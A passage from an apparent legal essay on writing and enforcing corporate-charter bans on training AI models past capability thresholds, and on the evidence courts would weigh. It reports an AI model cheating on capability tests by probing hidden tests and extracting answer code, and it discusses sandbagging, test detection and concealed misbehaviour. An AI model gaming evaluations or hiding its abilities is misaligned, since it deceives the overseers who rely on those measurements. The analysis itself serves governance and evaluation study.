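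Laster's other main reason was that stockholders vote on charter amendments. If a charter could incorporate a private contract, the parties could change the charter by amending the contract, and the other stockholders would have no say. N-able and its investors had already amended their agreement once, in December 2021, changing the veto rights.

### Testing three drafts against Seavitt

Suppose first that the charter bans further training of any model that scores 70% or more on a particular version of a named hacking test. This draft is probably valid, because the score is a fact and the charter contains the whole rule for using it. Laster drew the same distinction between fact and rule when he discussed *Colon v. Bumble* (2023), where the charter gave ten votes a share to the parties to an outside contract. Their identity was a fact, and the charter spelled out its effect. It shouldn't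 matter if the test's questions are secret, because a stockholder can still read the rule.

A charter reference to the "current version" of the test would raise doubts, because whoever maintains the test could then make the ban stricter or looser without a vote. Laster acknowledged close cases, including bylaws that borrowed a definition from federal securities rules. That borrowing was less troubling than the N-able contract because the parties to a private contract could not revise the definition at will. Stark (2024), in *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*, reads the decision as leaving open references to public rules of that kind. A test maintained by an independent institute falls in between, since the company can't rewrite it but no government has adopted it. If the company maintained the test itself, the reference would be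 much harder to defend.

The second draft, which relies on a finding by a named evaluator, is the most legally secure of the three because section 102(d) expressly mentions a determination by "any person or body". Delaware's legislature has supported outside decision-makers before. After the Court of Chancery, in *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), disapproved of directors leaving a final merger price to a third party, lawmakers amended the merger statute to let the price depend on a person's determination.

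Even so, the charter should state the capability and leave the Evaluator to find whether a model has it. Laster compared charters to statutes, and quoted an old rule that lawmakers must set the policy themselves but may let an official find the facts to which it applies. A ban on "any model that the Evaluator considers too dangerous" would ask the Evaluator to set the policy as well. The word "determination" may be broad enough to cover that, but a challenger would have an argument. (How far an Evaluator could interpret the charter's own words is a separate question, which depends on the authority the charter gives it.)

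The third draft bans further training of any model that reaches "the thresholds in the Corporation's safety framework, as amended from time to time". This draft is the most doubtful because the thresholds are provisions in another document, which management can rewrite alone. If management raised the threshold for hacking a week before a model reached it, the charter's ban would narrow without a vote.

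The company could reply that adopting a threshold is an "action by... the corporation", and so a fact under section 102(d). But amending the N-able contract was also an action by the corporation, so this argument would cover that contract too. The company could add that AI companies publish their frameworks, whereas many private contracts are unpublished. That addresses public notice but not the problem of the vote.

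The best precedent for a clause like this is *In re Bicoastal* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a provision that barred a company from redeeming certain shares if doing so would violate any of its contracts. Laster distinguished it because the provision depended only on whether there would be a breach. Founders might therefore write that the company "shall not further train any model if doing so would breach its safety framework". That trigger looks more like a fact, but a judge could still see it as the same clause reworded, because a company can change its own framework alone, whereas Bicoastal's contracts bound it to other parties.

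Striking out the reference would do more damage here than in *Seavitt*. Laster treated the references to the contract as "nullities", and the rest of the charter could operate without them. Without the reference to the framework, the ban would have no threshold and the stockholder would have nothing to enforce. The founders could avoid this by copying the thresholds into the charter, but any change to them would then need a stockholder vote.

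The company might well attack the clause, because it is the one being sued. The Delaware Supreme Court's January 2026 ruling in *Moelis* may give the stockholder an answer. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a voidable act can be ratified and a challenge to it can come too late, but neither is true of a void act. An act is void only if the company had no lawful means of doing the same thing. The AI company could lawfully have put its thresholds in the charter, so the judge might treat the reference as voidable and refuse to let the company disown it after years of relying on it in public. The words "as amended" would be harder to defend, because directors have no general power to amend a charter alone.

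*Seavitt* needs to be read with some care because the law has since changed. Its ruling that the veto rights had to be in the charter followed the Chancery decision in *Moelis*, which the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiff had sued too late, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). By then, the legislature had changed the rule itself through Section 122(18), which has been in force since August 2024 and allows a corporation to make such promises to its stockholders by contract.

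The reading of section 102(d) doesn't depend on *Moelis*. JD Supra's *Chancery Decision Provides Instructive Guidance on Referencing Private Agreements in Corporate Charters* describes the 2024 amendments as having abrogated the decision, but considers its ruling on "facts" still instructive. Section 102(d) still has the wording that Laster interpreted. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), signed in June, didn't change it, judging by Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), which lists changes only to sections 242, 275 and 312. But *Seavitt* is one trial judge's opinion. Another Vice Chancellor would take it seriously but could disagree, and so could the Delaware Supreme Court.

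Section 122(18) also lets founders make a safety framework binding by contract. The company could promise a stockholder that it will not train models beyond the framework's thresholds. The promise could not conflict with the charter. The company and that stockholder could later cancel it without consulting anyone else, so it would lack the main advantage of a charter provision.

### What the example clause leaves unclear

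Suppose the clause is valid and contains its own threshold. The bare-fact clause, for example, bans further training of "any model that can" break into a defended network unaided. The judge can settle the questions in the middle column below from the text, perhaps with outside evidence about its meaning, but needs evidence about the model to settle those in the right column.

| Issue | What the judge must decide about meaning | What is left for trial |
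|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Does "any model" mean the model with its safeguards or without them? | What can the model do when testers remove or get around the safeguards? |
| Tools | Which software may the model use, and when does using it amount to human assistance? | How does the model perform with the permitted software? |
| Reliability | Is one success enough? | How often did the model succeed, and was any success a fluke? |
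| "Can" or "could" | Does the clause cover an ability that appears only after more prompting or training? | How much extra work did it take to bring the ability out? |
| The target | What makes a corporate network "defended", and does a replica count? | Did the network in the test or incident have those defences? |

The text gives the stockholder a good argument that safeguards don't remove a model's dangerous ability. The ban concerns training, which changes the model itself, while many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and block answers without changing what the model can do. Refusals are harder to classify because developers often train the model to refuse, which does change it. The company would say that a model that refuses to attack a network cannot do so. But in ordinary English, a locksmith who refuses to open a stranger's door can still open it. The judge would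 probably read "can" as covering abilities that a refusal hides, and leave the experts to address how deep the refusal goes.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it can't break into anything unless it is connected to software that carries out its commands. Reading "model" to exclude all software would leave the ban with almost nothing to prohibit, and courts avoid readings that make a clause pointless. The harder question is which software to include. Ordinary software that any attacker could install should count as part of the model. A specialised attack program that human experts spent months building for the test looks more like human assistance, as does a password supplied by the testers or a hint given when the model got stuck. Choosing the target is arguably assistance too, but treating it that way would exclude nearly every test, because somebody has to set the task.

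The clause sets no minimum success rate, and a judge who required success in, say, half of all attempts would be rewriting it. The stockholder would argue that one success proves the model can do the task, and that an attacker can try repeatedly with little effort. The company would answer that a single success might come from luck or a badly configured network. The most natural reading falls between these positions and requires that the model be able to succeed again, but not every time. Under that reading, a model that succeeds once in fifty tries might meet the standard if it is allowed thousands of tries and might not if it is allowed ten. Test results often depend on the number of attempts, so the judge's decision about how many to allow could settle the outcome.

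The difference between "can" and "could" matters for elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. "Can" is in the present tense, so if a better prompt is enough to make the model break in, the model already has the ability and the testers had failed to find it. If the model would need another month of training, it doesn't yet have the ability, and the clause would have to say "could" to cover it. A few hours of additional training on hacking exercises is harder to classify. The stockholder would say that it uncovers an existing skill, and the company would say that it teaches a new one. The judge can decide in advance that uncovered skills count and newly taught ones don't, but will need expert help to decide which of the two happened.

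"Defended corporate network" is the vaguest phrase in the clause. It might mean any company network with a firewall and up-to-date software, or only one where security staff watch for intruders and respond. "Break into" could mean taking control of the network or just gaining access to one computer. The clause does not say that the network must belong to a real company, and a ban that took effect only after an attack on a real one would come too late to prevent it. A judge would therefore probably accept a realistic replica and leave the parties to dispute how realistic it was.

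For this phrase the judge may need outside evidence, such as industry standards or testimony on how security professionals used the term when the founders adopted the clause. That evidence might show a settled meaning, or it might equally show that nobody had thought about the question, in which case the judge would have to rely on what an ordinary investor would have understood.

The parties could ask the judge to rule on these points before the experts begin their tests. Both have reason to, because tests against a network that no one is watching would be wasted if the judge later held that "defended" requires a security team. But the judge might prefer to see how the tests work before defining words that the founders left vague, and could postpone the decision until after trial. The experts would then have to test the model under each reading.

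## What evidence is there of what a model can do, and how firm is it?

Once the judge has decided what the clause means, or which readings remain open, the next question is what the model can do. There is plenty of evidence about leading AI models, but much of it consists of scores, which can change several-fold when testers alter the software around the model, the amount of work they let it do, or how they mark runs in which it cheated. Successes are usually firmer evidence than failures. A model that has broken into a network in a fair test can do so under the test's conditions, while a model that failed might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

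### What each kind of evidence measures

The two sides would probably rely on seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How often a model solves a fixed set of tasks | Work that is longer or messier than the tasks |
| Simulated attacks | Whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion on a practice network | Alarms and security staff, unless the testers add them |
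| Human-uplift trials | How much better people perform with the model than without it | What more skilled users, or the model alone, could do |
| Red-team reports | Whether specialists who try to misuse a model can find a way | How often an ordinary user would succeed |
| System cards | The results a developer chooses to publish with a new model | Raw data, and tests the developer did not report |
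| Internal test logs | What the model did in each run, command by command | Abilities that nobody at the company tried to bring out |
| Real incidents | What happened on a live network | How many attempts failed, and often which model did what |

The stockholder would want the logs most, because testers compute every score from them and a system card contains only what the developer selected. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon staff and outside weapons specialists (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cite a review that found no developer's report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They add that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but doesn't by itself establish whether a model consistently helps ordinary users.

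Real incidents are the most realistic but least controlled evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faced defences that no practice network fully reproduces, but nobody chose the conditions in advance or counted the attempts.

Independent measurements of the disputed model may not exist. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a new model late or not at all because its capacity is limited. If the model were unreleased, the company and the stockholder would have even less outside evidence.

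### Several numbers for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR times engineers on 228 tasks, has the model attempt each one repeatedly, and fits a curve to the results. In the original method, the curve is log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are estimated from the model's results. The horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which is 2^(α/β).

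In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules to get a better score. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ depending on how it treated those attempts.

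| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

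Suppose a charter banned further training of any model with a horizon above 50 hours. The whole interval is below that limit if cheating counts as failure, but the estimate is more than five times the limit if cheating counts as success. The logs would not settle the dispute, because both sides could agree on exactly what the model did. The judge would have to decide whether the founders meant to count results the model got by breaking the rules.

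The cheating would be evidence under the invented hacking clause. A model that finds and exploits a weakness in the software grading its work fails the programming task, but it uses some of the skills needed to break into a network. The stockholder's lawyers might therefore learn more from the runs that METR marked as failures than from the final estimate.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet the "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Like METR, a judge could rely on several imperfect sources when no single measurement is good enough.

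METR disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and it cautioned the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

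The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on that harness.

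Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the other to learn how well a model does with its maker's own tools. The higher figure is probably more relevant in a dispute about what a model can do, because preserving a model's reasoning is an ordinary product feature and gives the model no help with the particular game being tested. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, but many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did so without mentioning the difference in harness.

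ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is more complicated. An expert who treated a saturated benchmark as proof of a broader ability would have to justify that step separately.

Two tests of the same skill can give very different impressions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while Willison lists it at 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. The stockholder would cite the first score and the company the second. Neither score means much under the invented clause until an expert explains which tasks the model solved and how closely they resemble breaking into a defended corporate network.

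Scores also change when testers improve their methods, even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks and remeasured some older models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision alone could have triggered a charter that set its threshold in hours without naming a version of the test.

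*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data with a more flexible curve. For some models with short horizons, between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. This happened because tasks that take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, which METR's straight-line method could not reflect. METR's intervals accounted for chance variation in the sample but not for the choice of curve, so an expert who presents a 95% interval should have to explain which sources of uncertainty it covers. For 29% of the tasks, METR also relied on an expert's estimate of how long a person would need rather than a measurement.

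### What ten attempts can prove

The published test closest to the invented clause comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

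Suppose a charter required the model to succeed at least half the time. Ten attempts are too few to establish that a model with three successes falls short or that one with six passes. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The "exact" method calculates the interval from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts as C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10−k), where p is the probability of success on each attempt and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

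If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 6.7% to 65.2%. A model with a 6.7% success rate would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and one with a 65.2% rate would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5% of them. For six successes, the interval is 26.2% to 87.8%.

One half lies inside both intervals. A model that really succeeded half the time would manage three or fewer successes in about 17% of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in about 38%. With ten attempts, only zero, one, nine or ten successes would put the whole interval on one side of one half. Extra attempts narrow the range slowly. Sixty successes in a hundred would give an interval from 49.7% to 69.7%, which still just includes one half. (The 95% level is a scientific convention, and a civil court asks only whether a fact is more likely than not.)

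The same results are much stronger evidence if the charter requires only that the model be able to succeed again, which is the most natural reading of the invented clause. Three complete successes are hard to attribute to chance. Even if the model's true success rate were 6.7%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who let it try ten times would have an even chance of at least one success.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and they apply only to this one network. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the task's length had determined the odds. Models tend to succeed at a particular task consistently or not at all. A model that succeeded three times in ten on AISI's network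 could therefore succeed every time on another network and never on a third. Testing a model on ten different networks would be more informative than testing it a hundred times on one.

AISI's network also lacked many of the features that "defended" might require. Nobody was watching for intruders, the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, and it began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but AISI could not be sure about well-defended ones. If the judge read the clause to require a working security team, these results would not meet that part of it. The company would also argue that a model placed inside a network hasn't broken into it. AISI is developing exercises with active defences, which would address the objection about the missing security team.

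The improvement from three successes to six isn't conclusive by itself, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally able. But the newer version also finished AISI's other network exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, these results make it likely that the newer version was better.

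Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability and found that tests had used two different versions of the model under that name. In a lawsuit, the experts would have to establish which saved version produced each result. A company could truthfully report that a model failed a test even though it has since trained a version that would pass.

### A trial that both sides could cite

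Founders might have written a different trigger, for a model that helps untrained people make a virus in a laboratory. The best evidence on whether models can do this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

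The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The company would present this as a carefully designed trial in which AI made no difference. The researchers had registered the measure before the work began, and the staff assessing the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

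The stockholder would point to the rest of the results. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. The researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

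Each side would be describing the trial accurately. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could detect only a very large difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The absence of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help. But the 1.4 estimate comes from an analysis that the researchers designed after the trial, and its interval includes both no effect and a slight harm. The company's best argument may be that the top of the interval makes it unlikely that these models more than roughly tripled these novices' chances.

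The outcome would then depend on how much help the charter required. If any real improvement were enough, the 85.5% figure would look persuasive. If the charter required a doubling, the best estimate would fall short, though the interval would include a doubling.

A judge would also have to decide how much a trial of 2025 models proves about a later model. One of the researchers noted in a February post for METR (2026) that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year setting it up, whereas a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. An expedited lawsuit would probably end before anyone could design and run a comparable trial of the disputed model.

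Computer-based tests are quicker than hands-on ones and can give very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. Both findings can be right, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. A judge would need to know which ability the charter covers.

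Amazon's study shows how much can depend on the definition of the threshold. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited training write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Under one criterion, the model gave expert-level instruction if specialists rated at least 10% of the sampled sessions as expert-level or better. It met this criterion for all four types of weapon, with shares between 19% and 69%. Under another, the model had to improve some part of the plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. It met this criterion only for radiological weapons.

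In three of the four fields, results that would have stopped training under a charter that spoke of "expert-level instruction" would not have done so under one requiring "material uplift". Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades were specialists' predictions about what would work. After Amazon trained the model further to address the problem and updated its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Under a charter trigger, the company could point to the later result, and the stockholder could reply that the model had already exceeded the thresholds and that the retraining was itself further training.

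### Why a failure proves less than a success

The trigger concerns what a model can do. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure proves only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts it was given. Testers often find later that these were inadequate, a problem researchers call under-elicitation.

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, without changing the model itself. An expert who had taken the earlier score as the limit of Sol's ability on the games would have put that limit at no more than a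 third of what the model could score.

AISI deliberately limits its models in a similar way. In one set of hacking tests, it allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On the simulated networks it allows 100 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving when they reached that limit.

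A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. When first tested, Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", an exercise on industrial control systems. AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Within weeks, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the exercise.

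When a trial tests what people can do with a model, the result depends partly on their skill. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their experiments for it to examine. Participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that a leading model could enable, because better-trained users might get more out of it.

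Some developers treat an inconclusive test as reassurance. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection described a small trial comparing how much its new model, Beam, and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier had a large effect, but still concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A small and noisy trial can't support that conclusion, and a comparison of two AI models can't show how much either adds to what a novice could do without one. If a company relied on evidence like this to defend its compliance with a charter trigger, the stockholder's lawyers could easily challenge it on cross-examination.

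A model may also deliberately perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". They study it by building models that sandbag, for example by training a model to reveal a skill only when the user supplies a password. In experiments of this kind, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off certain internal components brought back more of the hidden ability and barely affected the model when it was not sandbagging. A stockholder's expert could try such a method only with access to the model's internal workings, which the company controls.

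A model can behave differently in tests only if it can recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' scores imply that, given one record of each kind, they would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest version did best.

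Recognising a test could distort a model's results in either direction. The model might hold back, which is called sandbagging, or it might cheat because it knows it is in a test or take risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The company could therefore argue that a model broke into a practice network only because it realised that the network wasn't real. That argument would be stronger if the charter concerned what the model tends to do, but under a clause about what it can do, the model has still shown that it knows how to break in.

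The stockholder would also need to be careful with this research. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment and noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but it didn't report that Sol had hidden an ability. The general possibility of sandbagging would not be good evidence that the disputed model had done it. Otherwise every failed test could count as proof of a hidden skill, and no company could show that its model was below the threshold.

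A model's success on a test can also mislead. The model might have seen the answers during training, received a hint from the testers, or faced a target with an obvious flaw. An expert can usually check the logs for hints and obvious flaws, and repeating the test on a new network would reduce the doubt about whether the model had already seen the answers.

How strongly a failed test shows that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. The company's evidence would be strong if skilled testers removed the model's safeguards, gave it good tools and a large budget, trained it on similar exercises, and ran it many times on several networks, and it never got past the early steps. The evidence would be much weaker if staff made five attempts with a standard prompt and stopped when the model failed. The logs would record which of these happened and how far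 the model got. A model that completed 30 of 32 steps before its budget ran out might have finished with a larger one, so its failure would be weaker evidence than that of a model that completed only three.

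## Who has to prove that the threshold was crossed, and how surely?

A stockholder who sues to enforce the ban on training must prove that the model probably has the forbidden capability. If the evidence leaves the judge undecided, the stockholder loses. AI developers apply the opposite principle in their safety policies, adding safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. A company could therefore sincerely classify a model as dangerous under its safety policy and still win in court.

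### More likely than not

The ordinary standard of proof in a civil trial, including one over a charter, is the preponderance of the evidence. In one Delaware post-trial opinion, the judge described it as "proof that something is more likely than not" and required each party to prove its own claims. The standard doesn't rise with the volume of evidence. The parties in *Basho Techs. Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* submitted 866 joint exhibits and twelve depositions, and the judge still thought the choice of standard "straightforward".

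If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. In *Delaware Coach Co. v. Savage* (1948), a federal judge applying Delaware law heard credible, disinterested witnesses on both sides of a road accident. The judge was sure that at least one driver had been negligent, but found the evidence about the defendants evenly balanced and ruled for them.

The burden of proof decides a case only if the evidence is evenly balanced, which the Delaware Supreme Court described as rare in *Americas Mining v. Theriault* (2012). A dispute about an AI model could easily be an exception, because the evidence may consist of a few test runs and two experts who disagree about what they mean. The judge can press the parties for more evidence and not get it. In a 2020 case about a failed daycare centre, the judge "at times implored" both sides to fill the gaps in their proof, but most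 of the gaps remained, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

When a plaintiff accuses directors of disloyalty, the burden of proof can shift to the directors during the case. In a 2013 merger case on the Delaware Courts website, it shifted once the plaintiff had shown that no disinterested and independent majority of the board approved the deal. The burden does not shift this way when the claim is that a company is breaking its charter, although a similar shift might occur if the company obstructed an outside evaluator.

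The company could also argue for a stricter standard. *Osborn v. Kemp*, the decision on how to read contracts, requires "clear and convincing" evidence from anyone seeking specific performance, an order to carry out a contract. To Delaware judges, "clear and convincing" means that the fact must be highly probable. An order to stop training looks much like specific performance of the charter, though the stockholder would call it an ordinary injunction against a breach. If he asked only for a declaration that the model had reached the threshold, the lower standard should apply.

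### When the company sues first

Before an expensive training run, the company might itself ask for a declaration that the model is below the threshold. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) explain that the Court of Chancery generally cannot hear a claim for a declaration alone, but section 111 of the General Corporation Law allows it to hear suits over what a charter means and how it applies. Judges can be unreceptive to pre-emptive suits. Sidley's *Sometimes the Best Defense Is Just … a Defense* describes *Markusic v. Blum* (2021), in which one founder of an aerospace company and his allies sought a declaration to head off claims their opponents might bring. Chancellor McCormick refused to grant it on the pleadings.

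The burden of proof is less clear in the company's suit. Courts usually start by requiring whoever seeks a declaration to prove the facts behind it, so the company would have to show that its model cannot break into a defended network. But the company would be suing only to establish that it has no duty to stop, and the stockholder would still be the one relying on the capability. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the Court of Chancery similarly looked to substance when it put the burden of proving a "material adverse effect" on the buyer, who wanted to use it to escape a merger.

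The United States Supreme Court took the same view of a patent dispute in *Medtronic v. Mirowski* (2014). Medtronic, which made heart devices under a licence, sued for a declaration that its new products did not infringe the patents. The Court kept the burden of proving infringement on the patent owner. If the burden had shifted to Medtronic and the evidence was inconclusive, Medtronic could lose its own suit and the owner could then lose a suit for infringement, leaving both unsure whether the products infringed.

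*Medtronic* does not bind a Delaware judge, but its reasoning fits a capability trigger well. On balance, the stockholder should carry the burden of proof no matter who files first. Founders can avoid this argument by stating in the charter who must prove what.

### How developers decide without proof

OpenAI's three statements about Astra in the summer of 2026 show how early a precautionary decision can come. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal results and expert assessments, and was still testing. It nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) "preliminary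 evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By September 1, it could write in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it "now believe[s] Astra meets" the threshold.

OpenAI had gathered better evidence by then. It worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect answers the model had seen in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two undisclosed flaws. When specialists tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

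The three weeks between the first statement and the last would matter under a charter. A ban on further training of any model whose critical capability the company "cannot rule out" would have applied by August 7. If the charter instead banned further training of any model that "has" the capability, a stockholder could not have won on the August statements alone. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it changed its wording.

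Anthropic's language is precautionary too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It does not treat the model as having "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel weapons. Even so, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which also restrict some legitimate biology research.

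On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the CB-1 threshold, and describes its earlier classifications as conservative. The passage concerns Claude Mythos 5.1, a model about as capable as Opus 5.5. Anthropic still treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability, because it is broadly more capable than the models the company had already classified that way. In a lawsuit, the company's lawyer would cite the stated doubt, while the stockholder's lawyer would cite the decision to treat the model as having the capability anyway.

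The evidence that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 is of a weaker kind. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on the model, most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on the model's failure to supply good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice when experts and non-experts probed it. Failures like these may well defeat a stockholder who has to prove that a model has the capability, but a company that had to prove that the capability was absent would find them harder to rely on, because a model can fail a test and still have the capability.

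### Would a precautionary designation be an admission?

The judge would admit the company's announcement as evidence if the stockholder offered it. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but Delaware's Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's own statements. The stockholder would therefore not need to call the person who wrote the announcement. The company could not use its own reassuring system card that way. It would normally need to call the staff who ran the tests, whom the stockholder could cross-examine, or fit the document into another exception.

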